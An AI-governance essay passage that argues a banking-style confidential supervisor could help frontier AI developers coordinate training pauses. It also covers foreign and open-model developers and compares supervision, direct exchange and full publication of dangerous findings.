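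Clauses like these make each company's decision to pause depend on whether it expects the others to pause. Suppose company A will pause only if it is at least 90% sure that companies B, C and D will all pause too. It thinks each has an 80% chance of pausing, independently of the others. The chance that all three pause is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so A doesn't pause. If the other three reason the same way, nobody pauses, even though all four would have preferred to stop together.

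A supervisor could replace those guesses with one statement that all four developers face the same requirement, with the same start and end dates. Developer A wouldn't need to know who was over the threshold or by how much. It would pause if it were 95% confident that the supervisor could enforce the requirement. This may be the most valuable thing the banking model offers, and it requires very little disclosure.

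The supervisor's statement would have to be true, and the supervisor would have to tell the other companies promptly if one broke the rule. It would also have to let all of them resume at the same time, since the first to resume would gain an advantage. Developers would need to rewrite their policies to rely on the supervisor's statement, because a clause that lets a company respond to whatever it believes about its rivals would still allow it to act on a guess.

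Companies can take some steps without a supervisor. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for the whole industry. The difference may partly reflect how long a company thinks it can wait alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that any one company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

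### Developers abroad and open models

If a fifth developer, E, is in China, the American supervisor can't test its model or order it to stop, so the supervisor's statement covers four of the five companies that matter. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. One pause of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead, but losing 75 days on each of four successive models would add up to 300 days, or about ten months. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on the chips China can buy and better security against theft.

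A country can sometimes influence foreign companies by regulating access to its own market. Britain, for example, would have more influence over a developer that wants British customers than over one that serves only its home market or its government. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a good domestic law can also serve as a model for other countries.

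The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could be used to report that E had paused, but someone would still have to check that it had. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto missile sites under a 1987 treaty. Training runs are harder to count than missiles because they look much like other work in a data center.

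Banking offers a structure for coordinating AI thresholds between countries, but it doesn't provide the trust they would need. The Basel Committee brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions and sets common standards, which each country applies to its own banks. Countries could similarly agree on a capability threshold and let each government test its own developers. They would first need to agree on how to measure the capability.

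Open models pose a different problem because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, the supervisor no longer has a company to sit inside once a developer publishes a model. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, so the supervisor has to act before publication. If D planned to publish its model, D would be the most urgent of the four cases despite having the lowest score, because someone might later use better tools to push the model over the threshold. If E published a similar model, a common requirement in the United States could no longer keep the ability out of circulation. It could only give people time to fix vulnerable software.

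### Direct exchange and full publication

A could instead call B, C and D itself, or publish everything it knows. The table compares these choices with confidential supervision.

| | Confidential supervision | Direct exchange | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks, if the tests are ready | Hours or days | Immediate |
| Secrecy | Officials see the evidence, and rivals may infer some of it | All four companies see the evidence | None |
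| Accountability | Officials can bind every developer, but outsiders can't check the evidence | Nobody outside the group can check or enforce anything | Anyone can check the evidence, but nobody has to act on it |
| Spread of dangerous methods | Limited, unless someone leaks or steals them | Three more companies learn them | Attackers and foreign developers learn them too |

Direct exchange is fast, and the people who receive the warning understand it. But A would be giving its closest competitors details that might help them reproduce the ability. They could also promise to stop and then carry on, and a firm agreement to stop could conflict with competition law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. OpenAI has moved toward a similar view. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by developers,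 together with government measures to help with monitoring and coordination. According to Parekh, however, OpenAI's later proposal for shared limits on AI capability did not include an enforcer.

Full publication is the most democratic choice, but it is also the most dangerous when the finding is a working attack. It makes more sense for findings that would help defenders more than attackers. A developer can also publish the conclusion and withhold the method, as OpenAI did with Astra. This warns everyone quickly and lets the public press for action, but every rival also learns that the ability is achievable, and the disclosure doesn't require any of them to slow down.

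The best choice depends on what A has found. If A's model has become dangerously capable, B, C and D don't need the details to take precautions, and a supervisor can hold them to the same ones. But suppose A has discovered a trick that defeats the safeguards on its own agents. Mehta notes that such a trick may work on similar systems at other companies before any of them can finish an internal review. B can't block it without knowing how it works, so A should tell its rivals directly and the supervisor at the same time.
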